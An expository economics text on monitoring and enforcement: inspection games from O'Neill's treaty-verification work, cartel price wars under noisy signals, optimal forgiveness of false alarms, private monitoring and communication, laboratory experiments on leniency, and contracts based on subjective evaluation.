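The inspector's prior belief about cheating should depend on the quality of the monitor, because the other side knows how likely it is to be caught. In O'Neill's model of this effect, the inspected party knows how much it would gain from cheating without being accused, but the inspector knows only that the gain is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The party gets 0 if it complies and −1 if it cheats and is accused. The inspector gets 1 if it doesn't accuse a compliant party, 0 if it makes any accusation, and −1 if it doesn't accuse a cheater. A false accusation and a missed violation each lower the inspector's payoff by 1, so its break-even belief is 50%.

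The inspector has an indicator that reads either "guilty" or "innocent", and it may choose at random whether to accuse after a given reading. The table shows the equilibrium with an old indicator and with a better one.

| | Old indicator | New indicator |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" reading if the party cheats | 30% | 76% |
| "Guilty" reading if the party complies | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the party cheats | 53% | 12% |
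| Accusation after a "guilty" reading | always | 62% of the time |
| Accusation after an "innocent" reading | 3% of the time | never |
| Inspector's belief in guilt after a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |
| Inspector's belief in guilt after an "innocent" reading | 50% | 3% |

A "guilty" reading from the new indicator is much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 7.6 instead of 1.5. But cheating is also much rarer under the new indicator, so the odds of guilt before any reading fall from 1.14 to 0.13. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds of guilt after a "guilty" reading, which are 1.7 with the old indicator and exactly 1 with the new one. If the party had gone on cheating 53% of the time, a "guilty" reading from the new indicator would have raised the inspector's belief in its guilt to 90%. O'Neill calls it "myopic thinking" to judge a monitor as if the other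 side's behaviour would stay the same.

As in the earlier game between the factory and its inspector, cheating settles at the rate that leaves the inspector indifferent between its two choices. Under these payoffs, that means a party with a "guilty" reading is as likely to have complied as to have cheated. Even if the indicator flagged 99% of cheats and only 1% of honest parties, cheating would fall to 1% and half of the "guilty" readings would still be wrong.

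The inspector is nonetheless better off with the new indicator. Under the payoffs O'Neill assumes, the inspector's expected benefit rises from 0 to about 0.77. O'Neill lists it as 0.73 with the old indicator and 0.89 with the new one, but those figures match the chance that the inspector makes no accusation. The old indicator is so weak that the inspector would do just as well to accuse everybody without looking. The new one reduces the chance that an honest party is accused from 22% to 6%, and the chance that a violation goes unchallenged from 36% to 6%.

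### A better test can bring more cheating

In O'Neill's second example, the old indicator gives a "guilty" reading for 44% of cheats and 20% of honest parties. The new one does so for 46% of cheats and 10% of honest parties, so it is more accurate for both groups, yet cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%.

The numbers in this example imply an inspector that fears missed violations so much that it accuses once it thinks guilt is about 9% likely. With either indicator, it therefore sometimes accuses even after an "innocent" reading. An "innocent" reading from the new indicator is more reassuring, so the inspector accuses less readily. The chance of being accused falls from 24% to 10% for an honest party, but only from 46.7% to 46.2% for a cheat. The party anticipates this small drop and cheats slightly more often, so unchallenged violations rise from 6.7% to 7.7% of all cases. An inspector that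 feared missed violations this much might see little benefit from the new indicator, despite the fall in false accusations.

The same reasoning applies when a violation would have been unusually difficult. In O'Neill's model, greater difficulty makes cheating rarer, and the inspector should demand stronger evidence before accusing. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash like that of a nuclear explosion over the ocean near southern Africa. Some commentators doubted that it was a test because the sea there is so rough. A country might choose an unlikely place because it would help hide a test, but the model supports the doubters on balance.

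### What the results depend on

A better monitor can make the inspector more sceptical of a "guilty" reading only if the inspected party knows how good the monitor is and responds to it. If the party would comply or cheat regardless, a better monitor makes a "guilty" reading more convincing.

The inspector must also be unable to commit itself in advance, for example by announcing its inspection rate. If it could bind itself to accuse after 66% of the new indicator's "guilty" readings rather than 62%, nobody in the first example would gain from cheating. O'Neill doubted that a government would keep such a promise, because keeping it would sometimes mean accusing a party it believed innocent and putting the treaty at risk.

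*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) analyses an inspector that can commit to a strategy in advance but does not know what kind of partner it has. The partner may always comply, always cheat, or cheat only if it expects to get away with it. If the last kind is likely enough, the inspector should set its threshold to deter cheating. Otherwise it should treat the partner's behaviour as fixed and weigh the evidence, and sometimes it should not verify at all. When deterrence is the aim, Weissenberger advises a threshold somewhat lower than the calculated optimum, because the inspector's payoff drops abruptly where deterrence fails, whereas a few extra false alarms reduce it only slightly.

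Each model is also limited to a single encounter in which only one side can cheat, and the cheating is all or nothing. The examples with indicators show that a better test can increase doubt or cheating, but not how often this happens in practice.

### The American demand for unambiguous evidence

O'Neill was responding to a policy debate. In 1981 Eugene Rostow, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, promised verification provisions that would keep ambiguous situations to a minimum. In a February 1985 report to Congress, President Reagan said that strict compliance with every provision of arms-control agreements was fundamental and that his administration would accept nothing less. A presidential commission on long-term strategy later called for agreements that would produce evidence clear enough for the government to decide how to respond.

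Earlier administrations had asked whether verification would allow a timely response to any militarily significant cheating. O'Neill thought this standard was better than the newer one because it concerns consequences rather than how certain the inspecting government would feel. An official applying the newer standard to the two indicators in his first example might have rejected the one that cut cheating from 53% to 12%. O'Neill also warned that opponents of arms control could block worthwhile treaties by demanding certainty, which no available technology could provide.

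The model leaves out one reason for this demand. In the first example, the new indicator leaves the inspector less certain and makes its decision harder, because accusing and not accusing are equally good after a "guilty" reading. This does no harm in the model, where an accusation has the same consequences whether the evidence is strong or weak. But a real government may have to persuade its legislature and its allies before it can respond. If they would not act on a 50-50 chance of guilt, the other side has less to fear from an accusation, and the new indicator loses some of the deterrent effect that made it attractive.

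Better instruments could have settled only some of the disputes over Soviet compliance in 1987. That year the Reagan administration listed twelve actual or likely Soviet violations, and the Arms Control Association, a group that favoured arms control treaties, replied to each. O'Neill compared the two documents and found that six of the disputes were mainly about facts, two were about the meaning of the treaty text and two were about both. In another case the administration and the association agreed that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and the last dispute was about the terms of a secret understanding between the two governments.

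## Keeping a long-term agreement when honest parties are sometimes accused

If the two factories on the river have no court to turn to, they can only punish each other by ending their cooperation, so the penalty F is the value of the cooperation lost. Deterrence still requires (q − p)F ≥ g, but F can't exceed what the agreement is worth. The accuser also loses the cooperation, so every false alarm now hurts both factories.

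### Price wars that nobody started

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) gives the classic model of this problem, in which several firms form a cartel and agree to hold back output to keep the price high. As in Wolitzky's example of a public signal, they see the market price but not each other's output, so a low price may mean that a rival overproduced or that demand was weak.

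The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to their competitive outputs for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel. A firm that secretly produces more earns more today but makes a price below the trigger slightly more likely. In equilibrium these two effects balance, so no firm overproduces, but weak enough demand still pushes the price below the trigger and starts a price war.

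Every firm can work out that its rivals had no reason to cheat, so it knows that weak demand caused the low price. It still joins the price war, because it would lose money by holding back alone while the others produce competitively. If the firms trusted each other and ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk, and they would soon have no reason to trust each other.

Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel then cooperates for 40 weeks on average between wars, so there is about one war a year. These numbers are close to what Porter estimated for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. In the model, a stable cartel uses recurrent price wars to deter its members from cheating. Economists had usually read such wars as a sign that a cartel was collapsing,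 and some concluded that regulators could leave the industry alone.

*Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) reports that the economist Glenn Ellison re-examined the same railways in 1994 and found that the cartel had behaved more like a monopoly than earlier estimates suggested. But he estimated that the threat of price wars was too weak to deter cheating, and he found evidence of secret price cuts, which the model rules out.

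Like the cartel, the factories could both stop treating their waste for a while after any signal of violation. With δ = 0.9 and the weak monitor, a two-period break costs each factory about 4.7, slightly less than the 5 needed to deter cheating. A three-period break costs about 6.5, which is enough. Allowing for false alarms, the agreement with three-period breaks is worth the same as a steady 2.67 per period, compared with 3 if nobody were ever accused. If the factories instead ended cooperation for good at the first signal, the agreement would be worth only 2.07 per period.

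### What false alarms cost

Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce worked out the best that such parties can do in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991). Let V be the total value of the agreement to each factory while it lasts. After a signal, the factories end cooperation for good with probability α, which they could settle by the last digit of a published lottery number, and otherwise carry on. The expected loss from a signal, valued today, is F = δαV. An honest factory suffers it with probability p, so

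V = π + δV − pF.

Moving δV to the left gives (1 − δ)V, which is the average payoff per period. Call it v. Then v = π − pF, and the factories want F to be as small as it can be while still deterring cheating, which is g/(q − p). Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by p gives

v = π − g/(ℓ − 1).

With the weak monitor, ℓ is 5 and the loss is 1/4, or 0.25, per period, so each factory averages 2.75. With the better monitor, ℓ is 40 and the loss is 1/39, or about 0.026.

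The rule that achieves this is far milder than "never comply again". At δ = 0.9, a factory loses 0.9 × 27.5 = 24.75 if cooperation ends, about five times the loss needed to deter cheating, so the factories should end it with only a one-in-five chance after each signal. The agreement then lasts about 99 periods on average, instead of 20 if the first signal ends it. With the better monitor, the chance should be about one in 21. A short break after every signal works almost as well as a small chance of a permanent one. The three-period break does slightly worse only because breaks last whole periods, and three is slightly more than needed.

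δ does not appear in the formula. Patience matters for whether the parties have enough to lose, and with the weak monitor they do once δ reaches about 0.65. Beyond that, extra patience doesn't reduce the loss at all. More patient factories value the agreement more and so can end it more rarely, but each ending destroys more.

Cooperation is impossible if the formula gives zero or less, that is, unless

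ℓ > 1 + g/π,

which is 1.33 for the factories. Take a monitor that flags 26% of violations and 20% of honest periods, so that ℓ is 1.3. The penalty would have to be 16.7, and false alarms would cost an honest factory 3.33 per period, more than the 3 it gets from cooperating. A regulator with large enough fines could still deter cheating with this monitor. The factories cannot, however patient they are, because everything they take from each other has to come out of the agreement itself.

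The formula assumes that signals are public, that both factories comply until the agreement ends, that a signal hurts both equally, and that they react to each signal as it arrives.

### Holding back the readings

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found that the parties can do better by receiving information less often. Suppose a laboratory publishes its readings only in blocks of four, and the factories consider ending cooperation only if all four readings in a block indicate a violation. If the factories are honest, this happens in one block out of 160,000. If one of them cheats in one of the four periods, it happens in one out of 32,000, five times as often.

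The likelihood ratio for a single violation is still 5, so honest parties still lose 0.25 on average from the penalty that deters it. But because the same threat now covers four periods, they bear that loss once every four periods, or about 0.06 per period. A factory that cheats twice in a block makes the penalty 25 times as likely, so it gains 2 but adds 6 to its expected losses.

This works only if the readings stay sealed. If a factory learned that its first reading was clean, it could cheat safely in the other three periods, because the block could no longer lead to punishment.

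The drawback is that a penalty so rare has to be enormous, 40,000 times the gain from cheating. The agreement can be worth that much only if the interest rate is below about 0.007% per period. That is about 2.7% a year if a period is a day, which is plausible, but if a period is a month, almost nobody is patient enough. Publishing readings in pairs halves the loss, but it needs a penalty of only 100 times the gain and works once δ is about 0.97. Delay may also be unacceptable for other reasons. Nuclear inspectors, for example, want to detect a diversion of plutonium within weeks.

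### Dead fish and otters

Waiting matters most when the evidence consists of signs of good conduct. If the factories have no laboratory, they might watch for dead fish, which are more common when somebody cheats, or for otters, which visit more often when the river is clean. If they watch for otters, the sign of a violation is that none has appeared.

Suppose both kinds of evidence are equally good over a whole period. Dead fish turn up with probability 5% if both factories comply and 25% if one cheats, and the chances of seeing no otter are also 5% and 25%. Now suppose the factories review the evidence and adjust their conduct several times per period.

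| Reviews per period | Likelihood ratio, dead fish | Loss per period | Likelihood ratio, no otters | Loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 2.02 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 0.22 | 1.2 | cooperation impossible |

Dead fish are rare, so shortening the interval reduces the chance of finding one by roughly the same proportion whether or not somebody cheats, and a dead fish remains about equally strong evidence of cheating. But in a quarter of a period, there is a 47% chance of seeing no otter even if both comply, so the absence of otters is only weak evidence of cheating. Reacting every time no otter appears would wreck the agreement. In Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce's model, slower reactions work better in a case like this.

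### Making the suspect pay the other side

The loss in the formula comes from punishment destroying value. The factories would lose much less to false alarms if the suspect could transfer that value to its neighbour. Suppose each factory's outfall has its own weak monitor, and a factory that triggers a signal pays its neighbour 5. An honest factory pays 0.25 per period on average and receives 0.25, so it keeps the full 3. A factory that cheats gains 1 but pays 1 more on average. Nobody enforces the payment, but a factory will make it if refusing would end an agreement worth 27 from the next period on. If a fifth of each payment were lost in transfer, each factory would lose 0.05 per period to false alarms instead of 0.25.

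Cartels have done something similar. According to *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015), Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) and a later paper by the same pair found that cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins went to great lengths to share sales figures among their members. The members then moved profits around by selling to one another.

Without money, the factories would have to compensate each other with favours, which are inefficient. If one factory lets the other skip treatment for a period, it loses 4 and the other gains only 1. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin nevertheless proved in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994) that sufficiently patient parties can get as close to full cooperation as they like. A folk theorem says that patient parties can sustain any outcome that gives each of them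 more than it could secure alone. Part of the intuition is that both factories are sometimes falsely accused, so the favours they owe each other largely cancel, and patient parties can wait a long time before settling the balance.

Their theorem requires that a violation by one party change the pattern of signals differently from a violation by the other, so that the two can be distinguished at least statistically. One monitor downstream of both factories does not meet this condition. If the upstream factory had to pay whenever that monitor raised an alarm, the downstream one would have a reason to cheat, since its own pollution would bring in payments. The cartel in Green and Porter has the same problem, because the market price looks the same whoever overproduced. Its members also can't punish a single suspect, since their only punishment is to produce more, which hurts everyone.

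*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) works through an example of this kind. A bad signal has a 10% chance if both players cooperate and a 20% chance if only one defects, so ℓ is 2 and the formula's loss equals the whole gain from cheating. If both defect, the chance is 90%, so when each player sometimes cheats on purpose, the other's cheating is easier to detect. This raises the best symmetric payoff by about 4%. But the players must then be exactly indifferent between cheating and complying, which depends on the precise discount factor. Cavounidis and colleagues show that such schemes generally fail if the parties know only that they are all fairly patient, while the simpler rule, under which each player strictly prefers to comply, still works.

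### Better signals and more patience

In O'Neill's one-shot examples, a more accurate indicator could bring more cheating. This is less of a risk in long-term agreements with public signals. Michihiro Kandori proved in 1992 that more accurate monitoring can enlarge but never shrink the set of outcomes that the parties can sustain, because they can always respond as if the evidence were less accurate. His result doesn't establish how much they gain, or whether they will pick one of the better outcomes.

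Whether an agreement can work depends on how often signals occur as well as on the likelihood ratio. Suppose the weak monitor runs in only one period in ten, at random, so that p is 0.5% and q is 2.5%. The likelihood ratio is still 5 and the loss is still 0.25, but because signals are rarer, δ has to be at least 0.95 instead of 0.65. The factories' discount rate per period can then be only a tenth as high.

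Classic folk theorems do not address this trade-off, because they hold the quality of monitoring fixed and let patience grow without limit. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, let both vary and prove an upper bound on the strength of the parties' incentives. The bound depends on the discount factor, the precision of the monitoring and how much payoffs vary when everybody behaves as agreed. It covers both public and private signals, and it is tight when the parties are very patient and the monitoring is very poor.

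Large groups have more trouble sustaining cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky, in *Repeated games with many players*, find that cooperation is impossible if the signals' information per member is much smaller than the discount rate. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for signals that barely respond to any one member. Members then act in every period nearly as they would if they met only once. A treaty with a hundred signatories and one global measurement could easily be in this position.

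### Testing a promise to act at random

Sometimes the agreed conduct is itself random, as when an inspector promises to visit a factory in one period in five, on unpredictable dates. The factory sees whether the inspector comes each period, but a stretch without visits doesn't prove that the inspector broke the promise. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies agreements like this. The parties cooperate, run a statistical test on what they have seen, and punish permanently once the test rejects the claim that the others are keeping their word.

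One of their two methods uses a test that stays valid however long it runs. In a simple version for checking the inspector, the factory starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each period without a visit, and multiplies it by 0.5 after each visit. If the inspector keeps the promise, the score stays the same on average, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. If the visits stop altogether, the score reaches 20 after 26 periods. If the inspector comes half as often as promised, it takes about 80 periods on average.

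With this method, an honest party faces only a small chance of ever being punished by mistake, whereas under the rules above a false alarm will sooner or later end any agreement that allows for a permanent break. However, its guarantee against cheating is weaker, because the result covers only parties that deviate in the same way throughout. Parties that change their behaviour are harder to stop. After 50 periods of honest inspection, the score has typically fallen to about 0.1, so the inspector could then stay at home for about 45 periods before the factory reacted. A clean record therefore gives a party room to cheat, as an early clean reading would in the sealed block.

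The second method of Capitaine and colleagues tests each block of periods separately, so no party can build up credit. It deters any pattern of cheating but, unlike the first, does not limit the chance that an honest party is eventually punished. Both methods rely on a somewhat relaxed notion of equilibrium that lets the parties ignore very unlikely histories.

### Noise in the laboratory

Field data rarely show what the parties knew or how patient they were, so economists have tested these models on students playing for money. Aoyagi and Fréchette had 240 participants at Ohio State University play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 25 points if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 28 and the other player got 15. After each period, the game with that partner had a 10% chance of ending, which stands in for a discount factor of 0.9.

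Both players saw the same number but not each other's choices. The number was 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had, plus random noise. The researchers varied the noise and scaled the payoffs so that mutual defection counted as 0% and full cooperation as 100%.

| Noise level | Likelihood ratio of a low number | Highest payoff in theory | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 84.5% |
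| 1 | 7.4 | 94.8% | 77.4% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 48.6% | 69.5% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0% | 46.7% |
| No signal at all | – | 0% | 27.0% |
| New partner every period | – | 0% | 41.8% |

The game has the same ratio of g to π as the factories' agreement, so cooperation again needs a likelihood ratio above 1.33. The formula π − g/(ℓ − 1) reproduces the theoretical maximum for noise levels 1 and 4 and rules out cooperation at level 10.

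Actual payoffs fell as noise rose, but by much less than the theory predicts. They were below the theoretical maximum when the signal was good and well above it when the signal was poor. With experience, payoffs moved towards the theory's predictions, rising over a session in the three treatments where cooperation is possible and falling in the other three. Most of this change had happened by the third partner, and the payoffs that fell stayed well above zero.

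Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that part of the gap comes from mistakes, which mostly lower payoffs when the best strategy is nearly always to cooperate and raise them when it is to defect. They had also chosen payoffs that favour cooperation. Neither point fully explains why people at noise level 10 still reacted to the number, which in theory was too unreliable to be useful to them.

### Slow to anger

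*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) added a different kind of noise. Its 384 participants at Harvard chose to cooperate or defect, and the computer sometimes reversed the choice. Each player saw the other's resulting action but not the intended one. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. The table shows the treatments in which cooperating gave the other player four times what it cost.

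| | No errors | 1 in 16 choices reversed | 1 in 8 choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Cooperated again after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |

People became much more lenient when a defection might have been an accident, and many gave this reason in a questionnaire. They still responded to incentives, cooperating 32% of the time in the one treatment where the benefit was too small for any cooperative equilibrium to exist, compared with 49% to 61% in the other treatments with the same error rate.

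In each treatment that allowed a cooperative equilibrium, a lenient strategy also had the highest expected payoff of those in use. When the benefit of cooperating was four times the cost, a player who defected only after two defections in a row could expect 29.7 points, compared with 21.0 for one who always defected. Even so, 23% of players in that treatment seem to have always defected. They rarely tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that a lenient strategy would have earned them more.

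Aoyagi and colleagues then compared three kinds of monitoring with the payoffs held constant. Their 206 participants at New York University saw either their partner's exact choice or a signal of it that was wrong 10% of the time. When the noisy signals were public, both players saw both signals, and when they were private, each player saw only the signal about the partner. In the last four games of each session, people cooperated 46% of the time with perfect information, 58% with noisy public signals and 46% with noisy private ones. The estimated share of players who used lenient strategies was 33%, 48% and 51%, respectively.

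A little noise did not reduce cooperation here, and there was more cooperation with public signals. In the published version of the study, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) conclude that the change in strategies reduces the effect of noise on efficiency. The first experiment of this kind found that cooperation declined steadily with noise. The form of the signal may explain the difference, since that experiment combined both players' choices into one noisy number, which did not show who had defected.

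### Is leniency a problem for the theory?

The theory recommends leniency. In the New York experiment, two players who stopped cooperating for good after any bad public signal would get only 37% of the value of full cooperation. They would get about 95% under the much milder rule given by the formula, which is to ignore a single bad signal and end cooperation about half the time when both signals are bad.

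People's leniency is easier to exploit than the leniency in the model. The model's factories ignore four signals out of five, but unpredictably, so each violation carries some risk. People in the Harvard experiment mostly waited for a second or third defection instead, and random leniency accounted for only a minority of the observed behavior when the estimates allowed for it. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating can exploit one who always lets the first defection pass, so "defect after two defections in a row" is not an equilibrium in any of the Harvard treatments.

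Noise sometimes makes a lenient strategy an equilibrium. One such strategy is to cooperate until two consecutive rounds contain a defection, then defect for good. Without errors it fails, because a player can defect once without punishment. When errors are common enough, defecting once is risky because an accidental defection in the next round may trigger permanent defection. Fudenberg and colleagues found that this strategy is an equilibrium with the largest benefit and errors in one choice in eight.

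Hardly anybody in the experiment exploited the lenient players, and there was little to gain by it. The best cooperative strategy earned 0.2% to 5.3% less than the best exploitative one would have, depending on the treatment. Players took an average of 1.3 seconds over each decision and earned about $22. A company or a government can spend months working out how many bad readings the other side will overlook, and the gain may be worth millions. Southern Water's staff found the gap in the rules for sampling sewage and used it for years. With parties like these, it is probably safer to assume that they will use up any tolerance they can predict, and to be lenient at random.

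## When each side sees different evidence

The rules for forgiving false alarms assume that both factories see every signal and can react to it together. Suppose each factory tests the water at the other's outfall and keeps the results to itself. Each test has the better monitor's error rates, so it wrongly flags an honest factory 2% of the time and catches a cheat 80% of the time. The two tests err independently. Each factory has agreed to comply until it gets a bad reading and never to comply again.

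### Why nobody wants to punish

In the first period, the upstream factory gets a bad reading. It knows its neighbour meant to comply, so the reading must be a false alarm. It also complied itself, so there is a 98% chance that the neighbour's own reading was clean and the neighbour will keep treating its waste. With δ = 0.9, the upstream factory expects about 22.1 in total if it ignores the reading, but only about 4.8 if it follows the agreement and stops treating its own waste, because the neighbour would soon notice and stop too. It therefore ignores the reading. But the neighbour can predict this, so the threat to stop treating gives it no reason to comply.

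Green and Porter's cartel avoids this problem because every member sees the low price and expects the others to act on it. The upstream factory can't expect its neighbour to act, because the neighbour probably saw nothing wrong.

Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, consider two traders who exchange mangoes for lychees when good fruit occasionally spoils on the way. If both traders could see what arrived at each end, they could exchange good fruit in the first of two seasons and poorer fruit in the second, because each could threaten to refuse the second trade if bad fruit arrived in the first. If the traders see only the fruit they receive, and the two shipments spoil independently, no equilibrium has both sending good fruit for certain in the first season, however rarely fruit spoils.

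A factory that does punish causes a different problem. Suppose each factory treats its waste unless its last reading of the other was bad. After a false alarm, the upstream factory skips treatment for one period. The neighbour doesn't know about the false alarm, so this looks like unprovoked cheating, and it skips treatment in the next period. The upstream factory then skips in turn, and the retaliation continues until a test misses a violation. That takes five skipped treatments on average, and would never happen if the tests caught every violation.

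### Cooperating without talking

The difficulty shrinks if the two tests tend to err at the same time, for example because a storm muddies the whole river. *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000) gives the probability that the other side saw a good signal when both sides complied and you saw a bad one. With independent errors of 10%, it is 90%. If half of each side's errors coincided with the other's, it would be 50%, and punishment would be less likely to surprise the other side. With enough correlation, "stop after a bad reading" becomes an equilibrium again.

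With independent errors, the parties can make a bad reading more informative by sometimes cheating on purpose. If each factory had a 10% chance of cheating from the start, a bad reading would mean an 82% chance that the other was cheating. Tadashi Sekiguchi used this idea in 1997 to build an equilibrium close to full cooperation when signals are accurate. The method is harder to use when the parties are patient, because a factory with δ = 0.9 has so much to lose that it would want to be about 94% sure the other was cheating before it stopped treating. Bhaskar and Obara suggest restarting the agreement at random dates that both can see, or splitting it into, say, three agreements that each cover every third period, so that less future value depends on each decision.

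A simpler method is to retaliate at random, just often enough that the other side gains nothing by cheating and loses nothing by complying. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, call this generous tit-for-tat. Let B be what one party's compliance is worth to the other. After a bad reading, a party should cheat more often than after a good one by

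w = g / (δ(q − p)B).

For the factories, g is 1, and B is 4 because a factory gets 3 rather than −1 when its neighbour complies. With the better monitor, w is 36%, so a factory that always complies after a clean reading should skip treatment after about one bad reading in three. An honest neighbour then loses about 0.026 per period, the same as the formula g/(ℓ − 1) gives for a public signal.

So when evidence is good, keeping it private need not make cooperation harder. With the weak monitor, though, w would have to exceed 100% no matter how patient the factories were, whereas a δ of about 0.65 would be enough if the same monitor's evidence were public. Matsushima (2004) proves in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that extremely patient parties can cooperate without communicating, however inaccurate their signals are, if the errors are independent. But his parties must review long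 runs of evidence at once. A weakness of generous tit-for-tat is that a party made exactly indifferent has no positive reason to retaliate at the right rate.

### Telling each other what happened

Bhaskar and van Damme's fruit traders can't solve this problem by reporting what they saw. A complaint would deter bad fruit only if it led to worse trade the next season, which would hurt the trader who complained. A trader who receives bad fruit believes that it spoiled on the way, so the trader is better off keeping quiet.

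In longer relationships, the parties can write rules under which a report does not affect the person who makes it. Suppose a third factory joins the river agreement and tests the first factory's outfall with the weak monitor. If it reports a bad reading, the first factory pays 5 to the second. The third factory gains nothing by lying, and the payment does not depend on what the other two say about the reading. Like the earlier payments between neighbours, this one is just large enough to deter cheating and destroys no value.

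Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, built equilibria in which parties voluntarily report what they saw and proved a folk theorem for these equilibria. Their main example is a cartel whose members fear secret price cuts and see only their own sales. Aoyagi (2005) notes that several American antitrust cases concerned trade associations, through which rival companies exchanged information.

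Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, showed that delay reduces the losses that come with reporting. The parties store their readings for many periods and then reveal them all at once, which brings the same kind of reduction that Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found with sealed laboratory readings. Some readings are already hidden under private monitoring, because a factory cannot see the readings that its neighbours take of it until they report them.

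Besides honesty, these results require that the parties be very patient and all report publicly at the same moment. According to Obara's *Folk Theorem with Communication* (2005), both constructions sometimes make payments between two parties depend on the others' reports, which requires at least three parties. Kandori and Matsushima's result also requires that the remaining parties' evidence distinguish cheating by one member from cheating by another. Compte's result requires independent signals, because otherwise a factory that could guess from its own readings that no penalty was coming could safely cheat for the rest of the block. Even a slight correlation can be a serious obstacle when blocks are long. Compte found that two parties can almost always approximate an efficient outcome.

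Obara used the correlation between parties' readings to encourage truthful reports. If two parties' readings usually go together, a false report from one will tend not to fit the other's true report, and the rules can penalise the mismatch. This gives a reporter a positive reason to be truthful, and it works for two parties. The third factory in the example merely has no reason to lie, so a small bribe from the first factory could buy its silence.

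### When the judge also pays

An employer usually both judges the work and pays for it. Suppose an employer promises a bonus of 5 for good work that no court could measure. The worker saves 1 by shirking, and the employer's impression of the work has the weak monitor's error rates, so an honest employer would withhold the bonus 5% of the time from a worker who made the effort and 25% of the time from one who did not. That is just enough to deter shirking. But the employer saves 5 whenever it says the work was bad, so it will always say so.

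MacLeod (2003), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, studied how to make such a promise credible. As Lang (2023) recounts, he found that no contract can elicit an honest judgement if everything the employer pays goes to the worker, so some of the money has to go elsewhere. In his optimal contract, the worker's pay depends only on the employer's judgement, while the employer's total cost also depends on the worker's judgement.

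In the example, the contract could make the employer pay slightly more than 5 to a charity whenever it reports bad work and the worker reports good work. An employer that saw good work would then lose as much on average by lying as it saved. The worker has no reason to lie because their report doesn't affect their pay. If both report bad work, the employer keeps the bonus and pays the charity nothing.

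| Correlation between the two judgements of honest work | Chance that only the employer thinks it bad | Average loss per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

When the two sides' judgements are unrelated, the loss equals what the two factories lose under the weak monitor when their only penalty is to end cooperation. The loss shrinks to zero as the judgements converge. Clear standards and regular feedback could therefore save money by bringing the two sides' judgements closer together, even if they made neither side's judgement more accurate.

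Chen, Chen and Ho (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited*, confirm that pay should depend only on the employer's judgement if the worker dislikes risk and the employer is better informed than the worker. MacLeod and Tan (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation: The Effects of Timing, Malfeasance and Guile*, find that contracts are much harder to design when the expert who does the work reports first, as physicians and financial advisers do.

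Contracts that send money to a third party are rare, and the parties would always be tempted to split the charity's money between themselves. In a continuing relationship, they can lose the value of future dealings instead. Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) shows that when performance is subjective, the best self-enforcing contract ends the relationship after poor performance. If both sides observed performance, the employer could withhold a bonus and carry on, because the worker would know whether the complaint was fair. When only the employer observes it, a bad report has to destroy some value, or the employer could profit by making one up.

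*A Foundation for Efficiency Wage Contracts* (2018) derives a contract that many employees would recognise, in which the worker earns more than they could elsewhere, the employer reports only pass or fail, and the fear of losing the job provides all the incentive. Even an honest worker will eventually be dismissed, just as the factories' agreement ended without anybody cheating.

### Disagreeing for ever about the same readings

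In all these models the parties know how often their evidence is wrong. Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz dropped that assumption in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016). People who agree on likelihood ratios converge as evidence builds up, like the two observers of the missing plutonium, but those who are unsure what the readings mean may disagree even after an unlimited number of them.

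Suppose two inspectors watch the same factory for years and agree that 30% of its readings are high. Each initially thought the factory was as likely to be cheating as not. The strict inspector was 90% sure that an honest factory would give high readings less than 20% of the time, and 90% sure that a cheating one would give them 20% to 60% of the time. With the same confidence, the lenient inspector expected high readings up to 40% of the time from an honest factory and 40% to 80% of the time from a cheating one. Each spread the remaining 10% evenly over the other possible rates. The strict inspector now thinks there is a 95% chance that the factory is cheating, and the lenient one thinks there is a 7% chance.

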